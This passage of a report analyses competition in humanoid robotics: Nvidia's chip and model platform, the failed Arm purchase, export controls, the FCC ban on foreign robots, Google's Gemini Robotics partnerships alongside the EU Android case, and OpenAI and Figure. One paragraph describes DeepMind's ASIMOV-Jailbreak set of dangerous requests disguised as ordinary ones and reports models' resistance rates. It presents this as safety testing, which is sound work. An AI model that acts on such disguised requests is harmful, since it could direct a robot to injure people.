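DIGITIMES's *人形機器人「大小腦」雙系統架構 仰賴多元規格邊緣運算力處理器推動* (2026) describes the industry's move towards three layers of processors in humanoid robots. The top layer interprets images and plans tasks, the middle one keeps the robot balanced through fast, constant corrections, and the lowest controls the joints and passes on sensor readings. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's CUDA to keep other chipmakers out of the top layer in the short term. Those chipmakers have better prospects in the lower two, especially if they have experience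 with cars or their chips already work with Nvidia's system for connecting sensors. They would still mostly be working within Nvidia's platform.

A robot maker can still leave Nvidia by adapting its trained model to run on another company's chip. The expensive part is rewriting the surrounding software and retesting the robot. Safety work may add more to this cost than CUDA does. For example, once an outside body has examined Agility's system for detecting people, replacing the Nvidia computer it runs on would mean repeating much of the examination. A rival chip would then have to be considerably better or cheaper to justify the switch.

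Nvidia's investments are the third possible route. It owns part of Agility and joined Figure's billion-dollar funding round. It might give these companies early access to new computers, or better engineering support than their competitors get. How much it would favor them depends on the size of its stake, as the earlier incentive formula implies.

Suppose Nvidia makes a profit of $1,500 on each robot's computer and owns 5 percent of a robot maker that makes a profit of $15,000 on each robot (all three figures are invented). If Nvidia refuses to supply a competing maker that has no other source, it loses $1,500 on every robot the competitor can no longer build. For each buyer who switches to the maker it partly owns, Nvidia earns $1,500 on the computer and $750 as its share of the maker's profit. Refusal is therefore profitable only if more than two thirds of the competitor's buyers switch.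 If Nvidia owned the whole robot maker, it would earn $16,500 on each buyer who switched, and refusal would be profitable if more than about 9 percent did.

Small stakes therefore give Nvidia little reason to cut off other robot makers, though they might influence whom it helps first. The investments are not exclusive either, since Intel and Qualcomm, which compete with Nvidia in robot computers, have also invested in Figure through their investment arms. The risk of Nvidia cutting off other robot makers would rise sharply if it bought one outright, because the computer is a small part of a robot's cost and the profit on the finished robot could be much larger than the profit on the computer.

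### Control without ownership

Nvidia has influence over robot makers mainly because they use its tools. The usual analysis of vertical integration can miss this influence because it looks for common ownership. *Who Controls Physical AI?*, a 2026 article on antitrust law, proposes the term "orchestration power" for control of the interfaces through which AI becomes physical action. A company can have this power without owning the robots or every layer of the technology.

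The article identifies four sources of such power. The first is the interface between a robot maker's machines and a factory's operations, which robot makers have traditionally controlled. The second is software agents that coordinate machines, through which AI developers may gain power. The third is an open robot model, which can give the company that publishes it influence if many others build on it. The fourth is a complete development environment, and the article's example is Nvidia's computing, simulators, models and deployment systems. GR00T makes Nvidia an example of the third source as well.

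Nvidia could gain market power from GR00T even though the model is open and Nvidia cannot take back what it has published. If hundreds of developers build on GR00T, suppliers of sensors and hands will make their products work with it first, and Nvidia decides what the next version requires of those products. A competing model might be just as good but have fewer compatible parts. This mechanism is plausible, but the market shares above are weak evidence for it, because they would look the same if developers simply thought Nvidia's products were the best.

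*Who Controls Physical AI?* argues that existing law on monopolies, exclusive contracts, tying, discriminatory terms and refusals to deal can handle most of the problems, and it does not propose a new offence. It also warns that orchestration power alone doesn't justify intervention, because close technical integration may make robots, which are complex and can hurt people, safer and more reliable.

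This warning has some merit. If a camera image reaches the processor 50 milliseconds late, a company that designs the computer, operating software and safety functions together can trace the delay from end to end. Separate suppliers, however, might each find that their own part meets its specification. An order to let any chip work with Nvidia's safety software could introduce faults that nobody had tested for.

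But Nvidia could also use safety as an excuse to exclude a rival. An authority could ask Nvidia to publish the timing, accuracy and fault-detection requirements that its safety software depends on. If a rival's chip met them in independent tests and Nvidia still refused to support it, the safety argument would be much less convincing. Nvidia could fairly object to paying for those tests, so the rival could pay instead.

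American competition officials have so far paid more attention to chips than to models. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026) reports that at a conference in August 2026 he called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious", citing their almost weekly releases. He saw greater risks in the supply of chips, energy and construction, where a monopolist could squeeze the AI developers that depend on it, or a company could buy control of a bottleneck.

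Ferguson was talking about language models, and robot models have a shorter record and fewer established suppliers. The risk he described still fits Nvidia's position in robotics fairly well, though Casper doesn't report that Ferguson named Nvidia or announced a case. Officials who follow his reasoning and watch chips because models look competitive may still overlook a chip supplier that keeps customers on its chips by offering them models and simulators, often for free.

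### The purchase of Arm

Nvidia once tried to buy a supplier that much of its industry depended on. In September 2020 it agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers, many of which compete with one another. It didn't sell chips itself, so it had no reason to prefer one licensee's products to another's.

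The FTC sued to stop Nvidia's purchase of Arm in December 2021. It argued mainly that the deal would lead to input foreclosure, meaning that Nvidia would be able to withhold Arm's designs from its rivals, delay them or provide worse support. The FTC named three products for which Nvidia's competitors relied on Arm: computers for driver assistance in cars, networking chips for data centres, and processors for cloud computing. The driver-assistance computers are closely similar to the on-board computers in humanoid robots.

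The complaint also alleged that Arm's licensees, who told Arm about their future products so that it could help them, might stop doing so if a competitor owned it. It added that Nvidia might drop research at Arm that would help those licensees but hurt Nvidia. Nvidia answered that it would keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone and invest more in them than Arm could afford alone. Such a promise is hard to enforce, because an authority can check whether a rival received a design but cannot easily check whether the engineers worked as hard for the rival as they would for their own company.

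British and European authorities had also opened in-depth investigations, and Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022. No judge ruled on the FTC's theory, so the case shows what authorities are willing to challenge, but not whether they would have won.

Arm's independence now matters for robots. Jetson Thor and the computer in Tesla's cars both contain processor cores that Arm designed, and Qualcomm builds robot processors under an Arm licence. If Nvidia had bought Arm, both challengers named in Counterpoint's estimate would depend on Nvidia for a basic part of their chips. They would have had good reason to worry before investing in a competing robot computer, though Nvidia might have treated them fairly.

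An independent supplier can also come into conflict with its customers. Arm sued Qualcomm over licences in 2022 and threatened to cancel Qualcomm's licence in 2024. A jury largely sided with Qualcomm that December, and Arm later withdrew the threat. However, the dispute was about money and contract terms, and Arm was not trying to protect a robot computer of its own.

Nvidia needed approval from competition authorities to buy Arm, but not to develop Isaac Sim, Cosmos and GR00T in-house. Those products may give it more influence over robot makers than owning Arm would have. An authority that objects to them now would have to show that Nvidia has abused its position, which is much harder than challenging an acquisition, particularly when the alleged abuse is a refusal to supply rivals.

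### What governments can do through Nvidia

A supplier that serves most of an industry gives its government influence over companies that the government could not otherwise reach. American officials can decide which chips Nvidia may sell to a Chinese humanoid maker, even though they cannot inspect its factory or fine it for a dangerous design.

China has about 85 percent of the world market for humanoids, according to Chan (2026), in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. If this share and Nvidia's 61 percent both count robots and cover roughly the same period, they must overlap. Even if every non-Chinese humanoid had an Nvidia chip, those would make up only 15 percent of the market, and the other 46 percent would have to be Chinese:

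61 − (100 − 85) = 46

On those assumptions, at least 46 in every 100 humanoids are Chinese machines with Nvidia chips, which is more than half of China's output. The true proportion could be lower if Counterpoint measured sales value, since Nvidia's chips may be more expensive than the alternatives.

Unitree is an example of such dependence. Li (2026) reports in *Unitree, Nvidia expose humanoid robotics' biggest question* that the company develops over 90 percent of its core components itself. These include the motors, gearboxes and joint controls that many American makers struggle to obtain. But for the H2 Plus, Unitree turned to Nvidia for the computer, the model and the simulation tools, which started a debate in China about who really controls the robot.

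If the United States blocked sales of Jetson Thor to China, Unitree could still make robot bodies but would have to adapt the H2 Plus's software to another computer. This would be a setback for Unitree, but it has other models and writes some of its own AI software. A smaller company that had built everything on Nvidia's platform might not survive.

Sales of data-centre chips suggest that this kind of leverage weakens once it is used. American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced training chips out of China. According to AdValorem, Nvidia's shipments of data-centre AI chips there fell by 44 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier, while Huawei's rose by 86 percent to 572,000. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market dropped to 34 percent and Huawei's reached 28 percent. The Chinese government also encourages companies to buy domestic chips, so the controls were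 not the only cause, but they gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win against Nvidia's best chips. A ban on robot computers would probably have the same effect, so threatening a ban may be more useful than imposing one.

China has leverage over Nvidia as well. When its competition authority approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, a form of access remedy. In September 2025 the authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated competition law and the conditions of that approval. One government can require a common supplier to make sales that another government forbids.

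Governments have used this leverage for national security and trade, but they could in principle also use it for safety. For example, an authority might require Nvidia to supply computers or updates only to robot makers that report serious injuries. Such a rule would reach dozens of makers through one company. It would not reach Tesla, which designs its own chip, so American officials would need a separate rule for it. Within the United States, it would be simpler to regulate every robot maker directly, so pressure through Nvidia would be useful mainly abroad.

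### The American ban on new foreign robots

The United States also restricted access to its own market. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it.

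A group of executive agencies convened by the White House, not the FCC, made the underlying judgement. The group sent the FCC a national security determination on 27 July, and the law required the FCC to act on it. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the agencies' reasons. They feared that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or take control of the robots remotely, and that the country would come to depend on a supply chain that others could interrupt.

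The measure covers far more than humanoids from China. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), it covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and have a sensor, a data connection and controlling software. That includes warehouse robots, delivery robots and the heavier household robots, but not cars, drones, medical devices or fixed industrial robots.

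A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of its component costs. This test comes from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing, and the threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC adds foreign produced robotics power inverters to covered list* (2026) notes that robots from allied countries fail the test just as Chinese ones do.

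The listing applies only to new models. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) confirms that people can keep using robots they already own and that shops can keep importing and selling models already authorised. The listing also does not restrict purchases by the federal government. A separate measure, which the House of Representatives passed in July as part of the annual defence bill, would partly fill that gap by stopping the Pentagon from buying humanoids from China and other "foreign adversaries".

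Unitree told investors that it might be unable to sell future models in the United States, but that its main existing products were still authorised (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). That could affect the H2 Plus, which was due in the second half of 2026. Unless it was already authorised on 28 July, it needs special permission before Stanford can buy one, even though an American company supplies its computer and its model.

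That permission, a "Conditional Approval", comes from the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. Applicants have until 1 January 2028. They must disclose their owners, their suppliers and the origin of the design and software, and submit a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring, floor space and investment. They then report on the plan every quarter, and the department can end the approval and bar them from applying again. Few regulators of robots have such strong leverage, but the department uses it to ask about security and jobs rather than the risk of a robot injuring someone.

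The listing nearly created a safety problem, because existing rules barred equipment on the Covered List from receiving even a security patch without special relief. On the day of the listing, the FCC (2026) waived this prohibition for software updates that protect consumers. According to Sidley, the waiver lasts until at least January 2029 but doesn't cover hardware changes. A maker could therefore correct a dangerous movement with a software update, but would need further permission to fit a stronger brake to an authorised model.

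In October the FCC gave such permission for the first time, the law firm Wiley reported in *Covered List Roundup*. Intel received it for its foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. At the end of October the listing was still in force, and the FCC had not yet adopted permanent rules on changes to older models.

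### Whom the ban protects

The US ban on new Chinese humanoid robots was partly meant to protect American industry. Reuters' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to bring fast-growing industries back to the United States as well as reduce security risks. American robot makers had lobbied for months for action against cheap Chinese humanoids, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. AP's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the Chinese government called the measure protectionist.

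The ban probably has little immediate effect on competition, because Americans have used Chinese humanoids almost entirely for entertainment and research, but its later effect could be much larger. The Chinese humanoid that Agility's co-founder described to the Senate costs about a tenth as much as Digit. The two machines don't do the same work, but as Chinese humanoids improved, they might have pushed American prices down. An analyst at Morningstar, an investment research firm, told Chan that the ban protects American developers from this potential competition without doing much to slow China's industry.

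The protection is uneven, however, because actuators make up so much of a humanoid's cost. By McKinsey's estimates, an American company that imports all of them can reach a domestic share of at most 60 percent, so its robot counts as foreign even if every other part is American. A company that makes its actuators in California, as Figure and 1X do, could import its computer and sensors and still count as American in most cases, since these account for 20 to 35 percent of the cost.

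Agility sources 75 percent of its components in the United States. If that figure is a share of cost, Digit meets the current threshold but would narrowly miss the 2029 one, which requires more than 75 percent.

A robot maker can also satisfy the rule by buying from independent American suppliers, so the rule doesn't require vertical integration. But few such suppliers make actuators, and many robot makers will have to build their own or wait for someone else to. Semafor quotes Andrew Kang, who runs a company that invests in robotics, as calling the limitations "almost impossible to solve for in the short term". By contrast, the head of Standard Bots, an American maker of robot arms that designs almost all its own parts, was taking calls from prospective customers late on the night of the announcement.

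The ban shields integrated American firms from Chinese makers and from American competitors that assemble imported parts. It favours companies that can afford to build component factories, and it could leave buyers with fewer and more expensive robots. Nvidia loses some potential sales to Chinese makers of robots bound for the United States, but it can sell computers to most of the American makers that replace them.

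The security benefit is harder to assess. Keeping out new models of foreign robots reduces the risk that a foreign government could order a manufacturer to misuse them. But careless software could still create the remote-takeover flaw that Agility's co-founder described in a robot with entirely American parts, and the Covered List would not stop its maker from selling it.

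## Google: robot models for other makers' machines, and the Android case

Google designs its own training chips and uses them to train its Gemini models, but other companies build the humanoids that Gemini controls. Google gives its most capable robot models only to partners it has chosen, while Tesla keeps its robot model to itself and Nvidia lets anyone download one. Google bought a humanoid maker, Boston Dynamics, in 2013 and sold it four years later.

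Google supplied software for other companies' machines long before it turned to robots. Most of the world's smartphones run its operating system, Android. The European Union spent more than a decade fighting the conditions Google set for phone makers, and the case shows how a company can control machines it doesn't make.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, introduced its first Gemini robot models in March 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) also announced a partnership with Apptronik, a Texan company that makes the Apollo humanoid. The second generation of models came out on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models. Gemini Robotics 2 moves the robot, and can now control a whole humanoid instead of only its upper body. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") plans tasks that last several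 minutes, sends the movement model its next instruction and checks progress. On-Device 2 is a smaller movement model that runs on the robot's own computer without an internet connection.

The results were uneven. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's own success rates for Apollo. The robot picked things up from a shelf in 76 percent of attempts, but from the floor in only 46 percent. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts and installed one in 36 percent. It sealed a ziplock bag in 40 percent of attempts.

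Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks and found that it had success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline and worked 20 to 30 percent faster. A 100 percent improvement could mean a success rate that rose from 40 percent to 80 or from 5 percent to 10.

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz also tested the model on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from loose bins in the order the line needed them and put them into a sorted container. It succeeded 96 percent of the time. The reasoning model tracked the job, and version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that its performance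 dropped only slightly when it moved to the real line.

DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. This makes the 96 percent hard to interpret. If a container holds ten brackets (an invented number), a 96 percent success rate per bracket would mean that Apollo fills only about two thirds of containers without a mistake (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). A 96 percent rate per container would mean that it places about 99.6 percent of brackets correctly. The number of attempts also matters. After 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80 percent, while 960 successes in 1,000 would put it between about 95 and 97 percent.

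### What partners get and what they give

Any developer can use Google's reasoning model, ER 2, through the company's online tools, but only early-access partners get the models that move a robot. Google also offered version 2.5 to its robot partners. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* names Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and the German company Agile Robots as partners and reports more than 100 "trusted testers". Others can join a waitlist, but the form on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page lists no admission criteria.

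Google has also invested in Apptronik, though the size of its stake is not public. Apptronik's first large funding round opened in February 2025 at $350 million, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, and Mercedes-Benz joined the following month. An extension a year later valued Apptronik at about $5.3 billion.

It is less clear whether the partnership is exclusive. Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership* describes Apollo as Google's exclusive humanoid platform for Gemini Robotics, but no public contract supports this. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that it would combine Gemini Robotics with its own humanoid, Atlas. Either Sacra is mistaken, or the exclusivity was narrower or shorter than Sacra suggests. Parada told reporters that Google wants to build "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", which would be difficult with only one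 partner.

The most informative public term is that recordings from Apptronik's robots train and refine Gemini Robotics. Apptronik expects the improved models to run its next commercial robot, Apollo 3. Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) describes a site of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin where Apollo 2 robots practise customers' tasks, partly under remote control. The company collects data in the same way at Google DeepMind, Mercedes-Benz and GXO, the logistics firm that also uses Agility's Digit.

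So Google gets data from factories and warehouses without running a fleet, while Tesla has to build thousands of robots for the same purpose. Apptronik gets a model that it probably could not develop on its own with about 350 employees. But its announcement leaves open whether it could take the recordings to another model developer, or whether a competitor such as Boston Dynamics would benefit from a Gemini model trained on data from Apollo.

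Much less is public about Google's work with Boston Dynamics, which announced joint research at both companies but gave no terms on money, exclusivity or data. The carmaker Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics, so Google does not control it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* reports that DeepMind hired Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, in November 2025. An expert in robot hardware would be useful to Google whether it planned to build its own robots or to make its models work on other companies' machines.

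### Who can refuse whom

Before Apollo works at a Mercedes plant, Google has to supply the model, Apptronik has to put it in the robot and Mercedes has to allow the robot into the plant, and each company could refuse. Tesla makes all three decisions itself when it uses Optimus in its own factories.

Apptronik is well placed to judge a new version of the model because it knows the robot's design and sees what happens across its fleet. It could keep an older version, ask for changes or switch to another supplier, for instance by adapting one of Nvidia's open models. Switching would be easiest if Apptronik kept its own recordings. If it lost the right to use them elsewhere, it would have to repeat months of practice before a different model could do the same work, so it might tolerate a model it had doubts about. A licence that required Apptronik to install every update could further weaken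 its ability to act as a check on the model.

Google may be able to replace Apptronik more easily than Apptronik could replace Google. Parada reports that On-Device 2 can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. If that holds for complete humanoids, Google could switch to a different robot quickly. Apptronik could switch models as quickly only if another developer's model adapted just as fast. The American ban on new foreign-produced robots helps Apptronik because it leaves Google with fewer humanoids to choose from in the United States.

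Google can refuse to supply a careless robot maker, and it may know more about the maker's conduct than most model suppliers would. A supplier normally learns how its model performed in tests, whereas Google receives recordings from customers' sites and could see a robot drop a part or move too close to a worker. These recordings strengthen Google's market position and also give it better information for stopping an unsafe robot.

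But Google has reasons not to use this power. It would lose a source of humanoid data and might reduce the value of its own investment. With On-Device 2, Google might only be able to withhold updates, because the robot already has a copy of the model. A maker that Google turned away could download an open model, so the refusal might change the robot's software without keeping the robot off the market.

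Mercedes has its own workers to protect, but it also owns shares in Apptronik and so gains if the robot maker does well. Agility's largest customer is in a similar position. Google also owns part of Apptronik, though the three companies are separate.

DeepMind also supplies some of the robot's safety checks. ER 2 can detect a person who comes too close and stop the robot. DeepMind tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands involving the movement model. Both models come from DeepMind, so both might miss a person crouching behind a trolley. A separate sensor that cuts the power when anything enters the robot's path does not rely on Gemini to interpret the scene. Apptronik offers Apollo on a wheeled base designed to meet existing safety standards for industrial mobile robots, so a buyer can check compliance with those standards as well as the AI.

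With version 2.5, DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for ER 2. However, this result does not apply to the version 2.5 model used at Mercedes, and DeepMind wrote the test it used on its own model. Because the test is open, Apptronik or Mercedes could run it on the models they use and add their own requests.

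### How Google controlled Android phones

Android is open-source, so a phone maker can copy and alter it without paying Google, but makers need a licence to install the Play Store, where users get their apps. In 2019, American sanctions stopped the Chinese company Huawei from putting Google's apps, including the Play Store, on new phones. Huawei's sales outside China collapsed, partly because of this and partly because of later restrictions on its chip supply.

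The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided in 2018 that Google had used its advertising revenue and its control of the Play Store to protect its search engine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), a summary of the final judgment, describes three kinds of restriction.

Google required phone makers that wanted the Play Store to install Google Search and the Chrome browser too. Makers could add a rival search app, but many people use what is already on the phone. The Commission compared phones in 2016 and found that Google handled over 95 percent of searches on Android phones. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, Google's share was under 25 percent. People who bought a Windows phone may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, but such a large gap is hard to explain by taste alone.

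Google also restricted altered versions of Android. To install Search and the Play Store on any phone, a maker had to promise not to sell a single device with a version Google had not approved. Suppose a company sold ten million phones a year and wanted to try Amazon's version, Fire OS, on 100,000 of them. It would have had to give up the Play Store on the other 9.9 million. Few makers would risk that for an experiment, so a competing version of Android could not start small and grow. Rival search engines also lost the chance to become the default on phones with those versions.

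Under the remaining restriction, Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile networks only if they installed no competing search service on any device in an agreed range. Suppose Google paid a maker €2 for each of ten million phones, or €20 million in all. If the maker installed a rival's search service on just one million of them, it would lose Google's payment on all ten million. To make up for that loss, the rival would have to offer €20 per phone, ten times Google's rate, even if its search engine earned just as much per user.

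### The fine and Google's defence

The Commission opened its investigation in April 2015, according to PPC Land. It later fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld most of the decision but annulled the part about exclusive payments, because the Commission had not properly shown how much of the market the payments covered or whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them. The court reduced the fine by about 5 percent, to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal, which ended the case.

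The exclusive payments were no longer an infringement, but the judges could still consider them as part of the economic context. This makes sense because the restrictions reinforced one another. Bundling put Google Search on the phone, and the payments gave the phone maker a reason not to add another search app.

Google argued that Android had increased competition. After the 2022 ruling, a spokesperson said that Android "has created more choice for everyone, not less" (BusinessLIVE, *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system*, 2022). AP (2026) also reports Google's argument that a free, open system had led to cheap phones and more competition with Apple. In Google's view, bundling allowed it to give Android away and earn the money back from searches.

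The argument has some merit. Developing their own operating systems would have raised phone makers' costs, and many small makers would never have entered the market. But Google would have earned a lot from Android even without the restrictions, because many users would have chosen its search engine anyway and Google took a share of Play Store sales. The Court of Justice accepted that Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained users' behaviour.

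Google also argued that the restriction prevented fragmentation. If every maker altered Android in its own way, an app written for one phone might fail on another, and developers would have to test dozens of versions. This is a real problem, but the restriction went much further than was necessary to solve it. Google could have required only that phones with its apps pass a compatibility test, but it also controlled phones that would not have carried its apps. The courts rejected Google's justification.

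The final judgment also makes it easier for the Commission to bring similar cases. The Commission doesn't always have to work out what the market would have looked like without the conduct, or show that the conduct could exclude a rival as efficient as the dominant firm. Barnett, who defends AI partnerships, would require such a rival before calling something foreclosure. The European approach lets an authority protect a young competitor that is not yet efficient because it has few users. The judgment therefore doesn't establish how many users the rivals would have won.

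### What changed for phone makers and users

Google had to change its conditions in 2018, while it was still appealing. From that October, companies selling phones in Europe could license the Play Store without Search and Chrome. They could also sell phones with altered versions of Android alongside phones with Google's apps.

Google then began charging European phone makers for the Play Store, reportedly up to $40 per phone. This gives its defence some support, because the free licence depended partly on the bundle. But Google also offered to pay makers that still installed Search and Chrome, which could cancel out much of the fee. For many makers, installing the full bundle probably remained the cheapest option.

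From March 2020, people setting up a new Android phone in Europe saw a choice screen offering Google and three other search engines. At first Google auctioned the three places, so a small search company had to outbid richer rivals to appear. After complaints, it made the places free in 2021 and lengthened the list. Google still handled more than 90 percent of mobile searches in Europe in the following years, and no altered version of Android became a major competitor there.

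Google's supporters can reasonably take this as a sign that most people preferred its search engine all along. The remedy may also have come too late, because by 2018 Google had years of search data that its rivals lacked. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, removing a contract term did not by itself bring back competition, though it did give phone makers a new freedom.

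### The same conditions in a robot licence

Google could write similar conditions into a licence for a robot model. The table gives a hypothetical equivalent for each of the three Android restrictions. No public contract shows that Google has imposed any of these equivalents on a robot maker.

| Android restriction | Hypothetical term for robots | Effect on rivals | Effect on safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
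| Play Store only with Search and Chrome | Movement model only with Google's reasoning model and cloud service | Developers of planning or fleet software lose customers | The maker cannot use another supplier's model to check the movements |
| No phones with unapproved versions of Android | No robots with an altered Gemini model or a competitor's model | A new model cannot start with one small product | The maker cannot replace a model it distrusts without replacing it everywhere |
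| Payments for exclusive search | Lower fees or investment for using only Gemini | A rival must make up for the discount on the whole fleet | The maker loses money by switching, even for a good reason |

Apollo's recordings do go to Google, but Apptronik presents this as part of a research partnership. The arrangement would resemble the Android restrictions if Google required all licensees to hand over their recordings and barred licensees from training other models. Rival developers would then lose the data they needed to catch up, even if the robot maker had not promised Google exclusivity.

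A ban on altered models would be easier to defend for robots than for phones, because a badly altered model could make a heavy machine hit someone, whereas an incompatible phone app just crashes. Google would also have reason to fear being blamed. But the distinction from the Android case still applies. Google could require safety tests for each type of robot that uses Gemini, and refuse to support altered copies that fail them, without restricting what the robot's maker does with its other robots. A rule against using any competitor's model would not make Gemini safer.

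Google probably could not impose such terms today. Phone makers accepted them because customers wanted the Play Store and there was no good substitute. A robot model that fails to seal a plastic bag more than half the time is not yet indispensable, and robot makers can choose among several developers or train their own. But the law the Commission used against Google applies only to dominant companies, so a small supplier may lawfully impose a condition that would be an abuse if it were dominant. If an authority waits for dominance, it may find, as with Android, that changing the contract then has little effect on the market.

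## OpenAI and Figure: from partnership to building everything in-house

Figure and OpenAI used to divide the work much as Apptronik and Google do now. Figure built the humanoid, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was to help supply its AI. The arrangement lasted about a year. Figure now develops its own robot model, and OpenAI is designing a humanoid.

### The partnership and its end

OpenAI had already given up robotics once. In 2019 its researchers got a robot hand trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, but the company wound the team down in 2020. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later explained that there was too little robot data and that other research was a more efficient route to human-like AI (Shao, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026).

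OpenAI returned to robotics first as an investor. Its start-up fund led a $23.5 million investment in 1X in 2023, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), a Chinese analysis of OpenAI's job advertisements. In 2024 OpenAI also invested in Figure, and the two companies agreed to develop AI models for humanoids together.

Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that Figure could not outsource robot AI because it would work at scale in the real world only if one company developed it together with the hardware. Figure also had a commercial reason to leave, since a model supplier can become a competitor, as OpenAI now plans to do.

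Figure presented its Helix model the same month. The first version uses two networks that run on computers inside the robot. The larger one interprets the camera images and the instruction several times a second, and the smaller one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure builds its third robot, Figure 03, largely from its own components in its own factory, BotQ, which had a planned initial capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year. No outside developer can now withhold the model from Figure, though the company still needs Nvidia's training chips and customers can still refuse the robot.

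### Gears, motors and a reorganisation

OpenAI was advertising 27 robotics jobs on 19 September 2026, up from 11 in May. 虎嗅网 found advertisements for engineers to design gears, electric motors and complete actuators, and to build test benches that measure torque, heat and wear. In an advertisement for a supply-chain manager, OpenAI calls itself "a growing hardware company" and anticipates high-volume manufacturing. Other new staff would run many robot workstations that record training data almost continuously, which would address the data shortage that ended OpenAI's first robotics team.

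虎嗅网 argues that OpenAI wants to design the robot's body because the body shapes the data, with the sensors determining what the model can see and the actuators determining which movements it can repeat reliably. It also cites a Business Insider report that OpenAI's early interests include robots for data centres. If OpenAI used its first robots in its own buildings, it would keep all the recordings. Like Tesla with Optimus, it would also have no outside buyer who could refuse an unsafe machine.

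In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company would build a humanoid robot itself. According to IT之家's *OpenAI将研发人形机器人，奥尔特曼称核心是打造“大脑* (2026), he expects an impressive demonstration in 2027 but thinks robots are still several years from walking the streets. Earlier in the year, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he had told an interviewer that OpenAI did not want to take over every company's business and would rather sell AI for others to build on. Robot makers that buy OpenAI's models now have some reason to doubt that it will stay out of their business.

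In November OpenAI broke up its robotics team. The researchers joined the main research group, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined the product group. OpenAI told Shao that this would speed up the work. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected to build robot AI on video-generation models such as Sora, which have to capture some of how the physical world behaves. They changed their minds when they found that the company's general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could direct robots.

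Money may also have played a part. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and Altman told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests". But OpenAI has not cancelled the humanoid, so a retreat from robotics is the less likely explanation.

### How a general model moves a robot

A general model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, learns mainly from text, code and images. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces how such models came to control machines. In 2022 Google used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. Separate software had to produce the robot's movements.

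In 2023 Google used 130,000 robot demonstrations to train RT-2, a model that could produce a robot's movements itself. It was the first robot model of the kind that Figure, Google and Nvidia now develop. Its largest version ran on four chips outside the robot and could give only one to three commands a second.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions without a separate robot model. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. It produced a good likeness within five attempts. It also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models.

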